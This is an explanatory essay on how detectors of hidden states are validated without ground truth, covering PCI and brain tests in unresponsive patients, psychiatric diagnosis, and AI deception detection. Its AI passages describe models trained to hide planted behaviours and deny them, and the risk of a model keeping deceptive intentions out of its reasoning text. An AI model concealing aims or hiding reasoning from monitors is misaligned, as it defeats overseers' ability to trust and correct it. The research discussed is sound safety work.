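# Validating detectors of hidden properties when no ground truth exists

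## What a detector's error rates are, and why they need known cases

A detector of a hidden property is a procedure that uses observable signs to give a verdict, or a score, on a state that no one can observe directly. Examples include a psychiatric interview, a brain scan scored by software, and a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. Anyone who relies on a detector needs to know how often it errs, and the usual way to find out is to run it on cases whose true state is known from another source and count the mistakes. That independent knowledge is called ground truth. Consciousness science, research on lying by AI systems, and psychiatry mostly lack it in the cases that matter most to them, and the substitutes they use vary considerably in quality.

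### Three cases

After a severe brain injury, some patients are awake but do nothing they are asked to do. The hidden property is whether they are conscious. The usual detector is a bedside examination, in which a clinician gives commands and watches for a response. In a newer test, researchers ask the patient to imagine an action, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and look for the matching brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, report such tests on 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside. The brain recordings showed a response in 60 of them. The recordings do not settle whether those 60 were conscious. As *From detection to decision*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty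 in these disorders, points out, researchers validate claims about experience against a person's own report, which these patients cannot give.

When a language model denies having any undisclosed aim, the hidden property is whether it has one. A detector can work from the model's answers to a large and varied set of prompts, or from its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. To test such detection, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models. They trained each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models named the planted behaviour within ten guesses in 35.5% of its runs, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. The researchers can compute these figures because they planted the behaviours. Nobody has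 that knowledge about a model that picked up an aim by accident in training. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

The last case is a young man who tells a psychiatrist that he hears voices and that strangers are following him. The hidden property is whether he has schizophrenia, rather than another illness with similar symptoms or the effects of a drug. The detector is the interview, together with his history and a published list of symptoms and durations. No laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis. It is also uncertain whether "schizophrenia" refers to a single condition, and this kind of doubt is greater here than in the case of the brain-injured patient.

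### The accuracy measures

Sensitivity is the share of cases the detector flags among those that have the property. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among those that don't. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the property.

A user who has just received an alarm wants to know whether the alarm is true, and sensitivity and specificity do not answer that until one adds the prevalence. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations with a language model contain a lie, and that a lie detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 95 of the 100 lying conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is 99. Of 194 alarms, 95 are true, or about 49%. With a specificity of 95% the false alarms rise to 495, and only about 16% of the alarms are true. In general:

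share of alarms that are true = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

For rare properties, a few points of specificity can determine whether a detector is useful, so a validation study has to be precise enough to tell 99% specificity from 95%. Common summary figures do not show this difference well. For instance, balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, with 0.5 as chance. In the example, it falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, while the share of alarms that are true falls by two thirds.

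The other common summary, AUROC, applies to detectors that give a score. Users of these detectors have to choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, and raising it increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC shows that some threshold might work well, but not which one, or how many alarms will be false once the detector is in use.

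A detector's error rates also depend on the population being tested. The centres in the study by Bodien and colleagues first tried their brain tests on small groups of healthy volunteers, and between 70% and 100% of the volunteers showed a response. Among 112 brain-injured patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) showed a response. The sensitivity measured on volunteers would therefore have greatly overstated the sensitivity in patients.

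### What an imperfect reference standard does

All of these measures compare the detector's verdicts with labels from a reference standard, which is the best available way of labelling cases. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, define a gold standard as a reference standard with a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, and they review what medical researchers do when they lack one. Even modest errors in a reference standard can substantially distort the results.

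In a set of 1,000 cases with a prevalence of 10%, a reference standard with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity labels 90 of the 100 positive cases and 90 of the 900 negative cases as positive. Half of the 180 cases it calls positive are actually negative. A perfect detector run on those 180 cases flags only the 90 that are positive, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, works through the same situation for a detector whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Its measured sensitivity and specificity depend on whether it errs on the same cases as the reference standard.

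| Detector | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Good, errors independent of the reference standard's | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Good, errors shared with the reference standard | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The apparent sensitivity in this example does not distinguish a perfect detector from a coin toss. In the row with shared errors, a mediocre detector even has a higher apparent sensitivity than a perfect one, because it repeats the reference standard's mistakes. In a further simulation, Foody scored a coin-tossing detector against a reference standard with 30% shared error. The detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was as high as 0.65.

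If the reference standard's own error rates are known, they can sometimes be used to correct the error rates measured against it. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a study that scored a cell test for precancerous lesions against biopsy, which has a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of 91%. When biopsy was treated as perfect, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65%. One correction formula raised this to 89%, and another lowered it to 50%. Simulations favoured the first formula, but only under conditional independence, the assumption that among cases with the same true state, one test's errors carry no information about the other's. When the errors were correlated, both formulas failed. The error rates for biopsy also had to come from an earlier study, which needed its own labelled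 cases.

If the bedside examination is taken as the truth about which brain-injury patients can follow commands, the brain tests have a sensitivity of 38% (43 of 112) and a specificity of 75% (181 of 241), for a balanced accuracy of 0.57. The 60 patients who tested positive only on the brain tests then count as false alarms. Bodien and colleagues think the examination missed these patients' ability. They argue that a positive brain test is seldom an accident, because the tasks require minutes of sustained effort and the statistical thresholds are strict. This is a good argument, and probably right for many of the 60. But it depends on knowing how the tests work, and the bedside labels could not have supplied it because they count all 60 results as errors.

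### The bootstrapping problem

For AI systems, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, conclude that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception that a proper evaluation needs. Philosophers had raised a parallel worry about consciousness much earlier. Alvin Goldman, whom Michel quotes in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, observed that finding some variable that goes along with people's verbal reports does nothing to validate the reports "unless V itself is an accurate measure of consciousness", V being the variable. The general argument is short:

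1. Measuring a detector's error rates takes cases labelled with their true state.
2. Since no one can observe the hidden property, only a detector can supply the labels.
3. A detector can supply usable labels only after someone has validated it.

Every validation therefore presupposes an earlier one, and no detector can be the first.

The argument is valid, so avoiding its conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Most validation strategies are based on rejecting the premise that only a detector can supply labels. Researchers test detectors on agreed cases, such as a healthy adult who is awake and talking, whose state nearly everyone accepts without a special test. They wait for patients to wake from an anaesthetic and say what they remember. Or they produce the state themselves, by staging a mock crime, telling a model to lie, training a belief into it or feeding a known signal into the instrument.

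Other validation strategies don't require labelled cases. Statisticians estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect detectors, and psychiatrists judge a diagnosis partly by what it predicts.

Sceptics demand that a detector be validated before it can label anything. Michel replies that this demand is too strong, because a procedure known to be inaccurate can still help calibrate a better one, as the bodily sense of hot and cold did for early thermometers. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that his reply falls short. Researchers rely on similar reasoning whenever they trust people's reports, find eye movements or brain signals that accompany them, and then use those measures in place of the reports.

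### When a validation is circular

Some validations only appear to escape the argument, because they deny a premise without justifying the denial. A useful test is whether a check could have come out badly if the detector were tracking something else. If it could not, the validation is circular, and its good result is no evidence. A validation can also be partly circular. Often a detector that tracks something else could score somewhat worse on the check, but not as badly as it should.

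Labels are contaminated if the detector being validated helped to produce them. Medical researchers call the result incorporation bias, and Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, place it among five main groups of bias in diagnostic accuracy studies. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether hand X-rays predict surgery for a broken finger, when surgeons use the same X-rays to decide whether to operate. It then describes a worse case, in which three studies of police evaluations for drug impairment used one roadside sobriety test as both the detector and the reference standard for impairment. Where other tests are available, the remedy is to build the reference standard from them alone.

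Shared error is harder to spot because the labels can come from a separate procedure carried out by different people. If a bedside examination and a brain scan both depend on spoken commands, a deaf patient will appear unresponsive on both, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The third row of the table describes this situation. Bodien's centres kept the examiners unaware of the scan results, which prevents contamination but doesn't correct a weakness the two procedures share.

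The remaining form is the selection of detectable cases, where the test set includes only cases that some detector could already identify. For example, researchers might label an answer as deceptive when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, states an intention to deceive. For the answers it catches, this label is about as clear as one can hope for. But Smith and colleagues note that it counts all unstated deception as benign. A detector that only picks up talk of deceiving would then score well, while one that also caught unstated deception would score worse, because those detections would count as false positives. Results on such a test set could not reveal the failure that safety researchers fear most, which is a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of the text.

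### Whether the truth ever arrives

Researchers can sometimes measure error rates later, once a patient recovers enough to communicate or investigators catch a model acting on the aim it denied. This is one reason why *Research considerations for prospective studies of patients with coma* advises researchers to verify the initial diagnosis again at several points during follow-up. However, a patient who is plainly conscious in the sixth month may not have been conscious in the first. The cases that are eventually resolved may also differ from the rest. Patients who recover speech are unlikely to be typical of those who do not, and the models that investigators catch may be worse at hiding their aims.

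In other cases the truth exists, but no one ever learns it. On the ordinary view, a patient who dies without regaining any means of communication was either conscious on the day of the scan or not, so the scan was either right or wrong. The detector therefore has error rates for such patients, but every estimate of them depends on an assumption that no one can check in these patients, such as that the scan works in them as it does in people who recover.

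In some cases there may also be no definite truth. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something we attribute to a system to predict what it will do. They point out that several different attributions can yield the same predictions, with perhaps no fact about which is correct. In their example, someone who has left a keycard "at home" may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The problem is worse for language models, whose beliefs shift with the prompt far more than a person's do, and some of the cases a lie detector scores then have no correct answer. The same may be true of schizophrenia. If its boundary is partly a convention that a committee could have drawn elsewhere, a patient near the boundary has no true label, and "sensitivity" there measures how well the diagnostic interview matches the convention. Psychiatrists can still test whether the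 diagnosis predicts the course of the illness or the response to a drug, but those tests don't give an error rate.

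## Testing on people whose state is agreed, then extending to others

Consciousness researchers get around the bootstrapping problem by starting from agreed cases. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect people whose state nearly everyone accepts, some conscious and some not.
2. Run the detector on all of them and find a threshold that separates the two groups.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Apply it to people whose state is in dispute.

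Freezing the threshold matters because a researcher who could move it after seeing the disputed patients could get almost any verdict on them. The last step also assumes that the detector errs about as often in the disputed patients as in the agreed cases, which the earlier steps cannot support.

### Turning a brain's response into a number

Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, applied this method to the perturbational complexity index (PCI). PCI is based on the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated (its regions affect one another) and differentiated (they don't all do the same thing). It is meant to be high only when both hold.

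To measure it, researchers place a magnetic coil against the scalp and send a brief pulse into a patch of cortex, a technique called transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). Sixty EEG electrodes record the next 300 milliseconds. They repeat the pulse at least 150 times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out. Software then estimates which places in the cortex produced the signal. It makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, with 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.

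A compression algorithm from the Lempel-Ziv family, which is also used in zip files, measures how much information the table contains. A row that reads 0101010101010101 can be shortened to "01, eight times", while 0110100010111001 can barely be shortened. Finally, the researchers divide the result by a quantity that depends on the share of ones in the table, so that a response doesn't score high just because it is large.

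Results from one of Casali's volunteers show why the size of the response is not enough. The volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 while awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief response near the coil, and PCI fell to 0.21. A much stronger pulse during sleep activated regions across the cortex, but they all switched on together and stayed on, so the table compressed well and PCI was only 0.23.

### How the benchmark cases got their labels

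PCI values in 32 healthy, awake volunteers all lay between 0.44 and 0.67. Casali's team also measured PCI in 24 of them during deep sleep or under an anaesthetic (midazolam, xenon or propofol), and those values lay between 0.12 and 0.31. Researchers have since used 0.31 as the threshold.

A threshold set at the highest unconscious score produces no false alarms in that group by construction, so the perfect specificity there is weak evidence. The gap between 0.31 and 0.44 is stronger evidence, because the groups' scores could have overlapped. But even if the team had fixed the threshold beforehand, zero false alarms among only 24 people would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

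The labels were also less reliable than they look. For the anaesthetised volunteers, "unconscious" meant that they did not respond to mild prodding or shaking. But *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* points out that people who are asleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine can have experiences they cannot report at the time. Casali's data on healthy people included one clear case, a volunteer in REM sleep who scored 0.46 and described a dream on waking.

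*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) labelled people as conscious or unconscious based on their own reports. The benchmark included 150 people, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries but able to communicate. Some were awake and could report their state directly. Others did not respond during the recording, so the researchers relied on what they said afterwards. Those who described a dream after REM sleep or ketamine counted as conscious, and those who reported no experience counted as unconscious. A threshold of 0.31 on the complexity index classified all 150 correctly.

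The dreamers are the most informative people in this benchmark because a detector that only tracked wakefulness, or the ability to respond, would have given them low scores. PCI gave them high scores, so it passed a test it could have failed. The validation also isn't circular, since nobody used PCI to produce the labels.

One confound remains, because every label depends on a report, and a report given after waking depends on memory. Someone who had an experience under midazolam and forgot it would be labelled unconscious, and a low PCI score would then count as correct when it was a miss. The same problem affects the monitors that anaesthetists use during surgery. More generally, Bayne, Seth and colleagues write in a 2024 review, *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, that it is often hard to tell whether a test detects consciousness itself or something close to it, such as the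 ability to report.

### What the threshold shows in patients

The disputed cases are brain-injured patients who cannot communicate. Doctors divide those who are awake into two main groups. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small and unreliable signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Patients in a vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes.

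Minimally conscious patients are a fair test of PCI because most clinicians accept that they are conscious, so a low score would count against it. Casarotto and colleagues found scores above the threshold in 36 of 38 such patients (94.7%). A later paper from the same group, *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, reports high scores in every minimally conscious patient it covers, including some whose ordinary EEG was inconclusive. But the margin is much thinner than in healthy people. In the 2013 study, the lowest score in a minimally conscious patient was 0.32, which is 0.01 above the highest score in an unconscious volunteer.

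The results in vegetative patients are harder to interpret. All six in the 2013 study scored 0.31 or lower, and Casali's team counted this as a success, listing the vegetative state with deep sleep and anaesthesia as a condition in which consciousness is "unambiguously lost". In the 2016 study, 9 of 43 vegetative patients scored above the threshold, and the researchers suggested that these patients might be conscious without showing it. The two results are statistically compatible, because if 21% of vegetative patients score high, a sample of six will contain none of them about a quarter of the time. But if a low score is taken to confirm the diagnosis and a high score to reveal hidden consciousness, no score in a vegetative patient can count against PCI. These patients' scores alone therefore provide no evidence about the test's accuracy, even though they are the patients for whom doctors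 need it.

A high score shows that the patient's cortex responds to a pulse as a conscious person's does, and not as it would in dreamless sleep. That is a good reason to examine the patient again and to be careful about withdrawing treatment. But the score doesn't show that the patient is conscious unless PCI's specificity also holds for severely injured brains. If none of the 43 patients was conscious, its specificity among them would be only 79%.

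Casarotto and colleagues cautiously conclude that the high-scoring patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness". However, the benchmark tested whether PCI tracks the presence of experience at the time, so it does not directly support a claim about capacity. A healthy person in dreamless sleep scores low on PCI but still has the capacity for consciousness in the ordinary sense, since they can be awake a minute later.

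A low score may also reflect nothing more than a badly placed coil. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that a pulse to severely damaged cortex may produce no EEG response at all, and they consider it essential to guide the coil with a navigation system in patients with brain lesions.

Recent work has used PCI in intensive care, where decisions about life support are most urgent. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a critically ill patient who seemed vegetative on a combination of other assessments, while TMS with EEG suggested signs of consciousness. The paper presents the case as a proof of concept, and one case is not enough to determine which of the assessments was wrong.

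A trial led by Massachusetts General Hospital plans to enrol 120 intensive-care patients at two sites and test how well TMS with EEG identifies conscious patients and predicts their condition after six months, according to its DecenTrialz listing, *Using Brain Measurements to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness in Adults*. The trial's MedPath listing gives the reference standard as a composite of behaviour, EEG during tasks and fMRI during tasks. This is a sensible choice, since nothing better is available, but the trial would count a patient like the one Fecchio and colleagues describe as a false alarm. If PCI detects consciousness that the other tests miss, the trial will therefore understate PCI's specificity. The six-month outcomes may help to show whether such patients were conscious when tested or PCI was wrong, though a patient can also regain consciousness after the test.

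### Covert command following and borrowed standing

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues used fMRI to test whether a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state after a road accident could follow commands. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. Each instruction produced activity in the brain regions that healthy volunteers use for the same task.

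Critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically, without any understanding or intention. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) cites additional data and earlier imaging studies to argue that the activity could not have been automatic, and that awareness remains the simplest explanation. The objection can at least be tested in people who can talk. If the word "tennis" is enough, the same activity should appear when a volunteer hears it in a sentence that contains no instruction.

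Such tests also miss many patients. In the study by Bodien and colleagues, they detected only 38% of those who visibly followed commands at the bedside. Those patients were conscious and could hear and understand at least simple speech. Some conscious patients are deaf or have lost language, so the detection rate for conscious patients in general is probably lower. The rate might be higher than 38% for patients whose only problem is paralysis, but nobody has measured this.

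Bodien's data do not show whether the tests are as sensitive in patients who cannot move as in patients who can, so the 38% sensitivity is not a sound basis for estimating how many unresponsive patients can follow commands. If the sensitivity were the same in Bodien's 241 unresponsive patients and there were no false positives, the 60 positive results would imply that about 156 of them can follow commands. If 5% of the patients who cannot follow commands tested positive, the estimate would drop to about 144.

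Bayne and colleagues call the argument for treating command following as a sign of consciousness "redeployment". Nobody validated this sign by collecting agreed cases and setting a threshold on them, either. Doctors already accept that a brain-injured patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, and the diagnostic criteria for the minimally conscious state include this assumption. Imagining tennis on request is a variant of the same test, with brain activity in place of the hand movement, so by this argument it should be accepted as a sign of consciousness too.

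This only works if the new test requires the same abilities as the old one, which is why the dispute about automatic activity was so important. If a single word produces the pattern automatically, the patient hasn't followed a command, and the old test's validity doesn't carry over to the new one.

Bayne and colleagues point out two limits of redeployment. It works only in populations where people already accept the original test, and it provides no independent reason to think that command following indicates consciousness. They doubt that doctors need such a reason for human patients, which seems right for patients who answer a variety of requests. Epileptic absence seizures are more puzzling, because some people follow commands during them. They apparently do so only with well-practised movements such as walking or clenching a fist, and it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious at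 the time.

Researchers could not have validated PCI against an accepted bedside test, because none measures the complexity of a brain's response. They needed to test it on people whose state is agreed. But PCI can give a high score to a patient who is deaf, paralysed or unable to understand speech.

### Calibration and transfer

Both detectors eventually face the same question, which is what a positive result is worth in a population where nobody has measured the error rates. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, gives a useful way to break it down. If C means that a system is conscious and I means that it shows some indicator, then

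P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)]

The left side is the odds that the system is conscious, given that it shows the indicator. The first factor on the right is the odds before observing the indicator. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often conscious systems show the indicator divided by how often unconscious systems do. For a yes-or-no detector, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate.

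Suppose a doctor thinks a vegetative patient has a one-in-five chance of being conscious (odds of 1 to 4), and the patient's PCI is high. If PCI has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 83%. Now suppose brain injury increases the false-alarm rate to 20%, which is about what it would be in the 2016 study if all nine high scores were errors. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.75, and the same score with the same threshold raises the probability to only 54%.

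The formula also shows why failing a command-following test is only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. With a sensitivity of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a negative result lowers the probability that the patient can follow commands from 50% to 39%.

Koch separates two problems, calibration and transfer, that discussions of such numbers tend to conflate. Calibration concerns whether the probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases assigned a probability of 70% have the property. Checking this requires cases from the relevant population whose true state researchers can establish independently. Transfer concerns whether the relation between indicator and property stays the same when the population changes. If it doesn't, a detector that is perfectly calibrated in one population can give misleading probabilities in another.

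PCI scores seem to differ between groups of conscious people. In the 2013 study, six patients who had recovered the ability to communicate scored between 0.37 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.43, compared with a mean of 0.55 for healthy volunteers. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026) used a variant of PCI in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, and Neuroscience News reports that the 28 patients with Alzheimer's scored lower than the 27 healthy controls. People with early Alzheimer's are plainly conscious, so a lower score need not mean a loss of consciousness. A threshold far below the scores of healthy young adults may be very close to those of conscious people with damaged or ageing brains.

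### From patients to animals to AI systems

Extending a test from healthy people to brain-injured patients is easier than extending it to other groups. Patients have human brains, many could report their experiences before the injury, and some will do so again. Bayne and colleagues suggest that recovery of full consciousness is a relevant outcome for judging a test. It provides a partial check, though it doesn't establish whether the patient was conscious on the day of the test.

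This check isn't available for animals. Researchers can compare an animal awake, asleep and under anaesthesia, and see whether a complexity measure falls as it does in people. But an animal cannot wake up and describe a dream, so animal studies have no equivalent of the group that did most to validate PCI in humans. A drop in the measure might reflect only the loss of responsiveness and have no connection to experience. It is also unclear which animals are close enough to humans for the comparison. Bayne and colleagues would extend tests in small steps, revising them along the way, but they note that the order of the steps depends on how one measures distance. Some measures of distance place a newborn baby closer than an adult octopus to a human adult, and others might reverse the order.

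Almost none of the original validation applies to AI systems. A language model has no cortex to stimulate. Someone could disturb its internal activations and compress the result, but the 0.31 threshold would not apply because it came from human EEG. The command-following test is easy to use on language models but nearly useless, because they follow commands whether or not they are conscious. Bayne and colleagues expect it to have high sensitivity but low specificity in such systems.

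Koch identifies a deeper difference, which is that AI has no independently established conscious cases and no generally accepted contrast between conscious and unconscious systems. Michel argues that researchers can improve a detector without a perfect standard, but this requires partly trusted methods and a contrast to try them on, such as waking versus dreamless sleep. For AI, researchers therefore take indicators from theories developed mainly on humans and other animals, and look for those indicators in machines.

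The most detailed attempt of this kind is the Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller, Duffy and colleagues built largely at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and describe in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). It combines 13 views of consciousness, from established scientific theories to the informal idea that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. Each view specifies which general features, such as attention or self-modelling, count as evidence. The features are tied to 206 indicators that are easier to observe, and experts estimated the probability that a given system has each one. The model gives every system a prior probability of one in six of being conscious, updates it separately under each view, and averages the results, weighting each view by how plausible experts find it.

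The evidence in the model counts against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively. It counts much more strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. It strongly favours consciousness in chickens, and even more strongly in humans.

The crucial inputs are the likelihood ratios, and no one measured them. The researchers chose them after reading the literature and consulting specialists, using verbal categories with fixed values: 3 to 1 for "moderate support", 8 to 1 for "strong support" and 50 to 1 for "overwhelming support". On its own, a feature with moderate support would raise the starting probability of 17% to 38%, and one with strong support would raise it to 62%. If researchers disputed such a ratio for PCI, they would return to the benchmark and count errors, but for a language model they would have nothing to count. Koch uses this probability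 model as an example of one whose probabilities may be coherent given their inputs but that no one can check against outcomes.

Shiller and colleagues acknowledge this. They urge caution about the probabilities and place more trust in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of systems. That is more defensible, though the ranking also depends on the chosen views and ratios. In August 2026 *The Economist* published an analysis that used the model with updated data and what the researchers call "a calibration process". This process cannot be calibration in Koch's sense for AI systems, because there are no known outcomes to check the model against.

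One check is to run such a model on agreed cases. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report from Google DeepMind and several universities, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) tried their Bayesian model on a human and a thermostat and got sensible answers for both. But almost any reasonable model would pass this test, since a human has nearly every proposed indicator and a thermostat has almost none. For current language models, the same framework gave probabilities from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories the user favoured and how they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. Testing on agreed cases at the two extremes does very little to narrow the range.

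Functionalists reply that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact and process information, and that the material makes no difference in itself. On this view, if a machine preserves the organisation that matters, the relation between indicator and consciousness should carry over, as it does from one human brain to another. Koch accepts that computational functionalism can justify this transfer if that condition is met, and that a difference in material doesn't by itself defeat the inference.

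It is hard to show that the condition holds. Global workspace theory, for example, says that information becomes conscious when a central store broadcasts it to many specialised processes. A language model might fit this description loosely but lack the finer organisation that matters in a brain. The indicator would then be present without the organisation that made it evidence. Functionalists disagree about how fine the description has to be, and human data can't easily settle the matter, because the coarse and fine organisation occur together in humans.

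Koch proposes comparing living neural tissue, hybrids of neurons and electronics, brain-like chips and digital simulations to separate the effects of material, pattern of connections and timing of activity. If changing only one of these made an indicator stop behaving as it does in brains, the case for applying it to other systems would weaken. An indicator that stayed stable throughout would pass a necessary test, but it might still be tracking a feature that all these systems share and that is unrelated to experience.

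## Replacing reports with eye movements and brain signals

The labels in the PCI benchmark came from what people said about their own experience. Researchers also rely on reports when they study healthy, awake people, though they usually want to know something narrower, such as which brain activity goes with consciously seeing a particular image. In a typical experiment, they flash a picture so briefly that people see it on some trials and miss it on others. They record brain activity throughout, sort the trials by what the person said, and subtract the "unseen" activity from the "seen" activity. The difference is a candidate sign of consciousness.

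### Why a report is also a confound

Someone who says "I saw a face" has also judged what the picture showed, kept the answer in mind and chosen a response. Brain activity from any of these steps can remain after the subtraction, along with activity from seeing the face.

Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, turns this into a general argument. To report an experience, a person has to introspect, which means attending to the experience and selecting something to say about it. If introspection requires some brain activity, N, then N will appear every time researchers detect an experience through a report, even if it contributes nothing to having the experience. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because N accompanies all of them. The argument shows only that N could be an artefact, since the experience itself might also require N. Michel adds that asking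 for a report can change early visual processing as well as what follows, so researchers can't avoid the problem by discarding the later part of the brain's response.

Separating experience from report matters most in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Global workspace theory and many higher-order theories give this area a central role in conscious perception. Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious when the person also has a mental state about it. Rival theories place conscious perception in sensory areas further back, and their supporters can attribute the frontal activity to deciding and reporting. *No-report paradigms* (Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2015) argued that relying on reports had for decades biased the search for the brain activity behind conscious experience, and pointed to newer studies that try to separate that activity from the activity behind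 the report.

### A rivalry experiment with the reports removed

The best-known example is a 2014 study by Frässle and colleagues, *Binocular Rivalry: Frontal Activity Relates to Introspection and Action But Not to Perception*. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image. People mostly see one image at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds even though the screen doesn't change.

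Two reflexes can show which image a person is seeing. If one eye receives stripes drifting left and the other stripes drifting right, both eyes slowly follow the direction the person sees and then jerk back, a pattern called optokinetic nystagmus. The pupils also narrow when the brighter image dominates. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants reported which direction they saw, and the researchers confirmed that the reflexes matched the reports.
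2. The researchers prepared a "replay", in which both eyes received the same image and the image really did change, to imitate the alternations of rivalry.
3. Participants viewed rivalry and replay in an fMRI scanner, sometimes reporting what they saw and sometimes just watching.
4. When participants were just watching, the researchers inferred the switches from the reflexes.
5. The researchers subtracted replay activity from rivalry activity, once for reporting and once for watching, and compared the two results.

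People also press buttons during a reported replay, so the subtraction should largely cancel out activity from the pressing. The remaining activity is specific to rivalry, and some of it might reflect the extra effort of judging a less clear-cut change.

Rivalry produced more frontal activity than replay during reporting, but much of this difference disappeared during watching. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes the reduction as near-total. However, when Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, compared the affected areas with those that earlier studies had linked to rivalry, the two sets overlapped only partly. Activity fell most in the left superior frontal gyrus and in the middle frontal gyrus on both sides. It did not fall significantly in two other rivalry-related areas, both in the right frontal lobe. That doesn't prove that these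 areas contribute to perception, but it does mean that the original study's results don't fully support its title.

The subtraction also limits what the study can show about consciousness. Block points out in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it* (2019) that rivalry and replay are supposed to produce the same visual experiences, so subtracting one from the other removes the activity behind those experiences and leaves the activity that goes with switching between them.

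### Where the circularity enters

Researchers validated the reflex measures by checking them against reports, so errors in the reports carry over to the measures. If people tend to call a patchy mixture of both images "left", the calibration counts "left" as correct, and a reflex measure that repeats the mistake scores better than one that detects the mixture. This is the shared error from the table in the first section. Whether the reports themselves can be calibrated is a separate dispute.

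A second gap is that the researchers observed the match between reflex and experience only in people who were reporting, then relied on it in people who were not. The second condition has no reports by design, so the researchers could not use reports to check whether the match still held.

One indirect check, Block notes, is to ask participants after the scan whether their perception alternated as usual, though nobody can remember the timing of every switch. Another, which needs no reports, is to test the eye-movement measure against motion that researchers control. *Perceptual reversals in binocular rivalry* (2018) did this with stripes that physically reversed direction, and its new method of analysis timed the reversals more consistently than earlier methods, including the one from the 2014 study. But this test establishes only that the eyes follow the motion on the screen. Rivalry involves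 two motions on the screen, so the test doesn't show that the eyes follow the one the participant perceives.

The match also depends on the images. *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, a study of patients with Parkinson's disease, found that eye movements indicated the perceived direction in these patients too when the stripes moved in opposite directions. But it also cites an experiment in which one set of stripes moved horizontally and the other vertically. People's eyes then moved diagonally, in the average direction, while they saw only one of the two motions. Block acknowledges that rivalry doesn't require consciousness, since it occurs in fruit flies and between images that people cannot see. A reflex might therefore follow the competition within the visual system whether or not the winning image becomes conscious.

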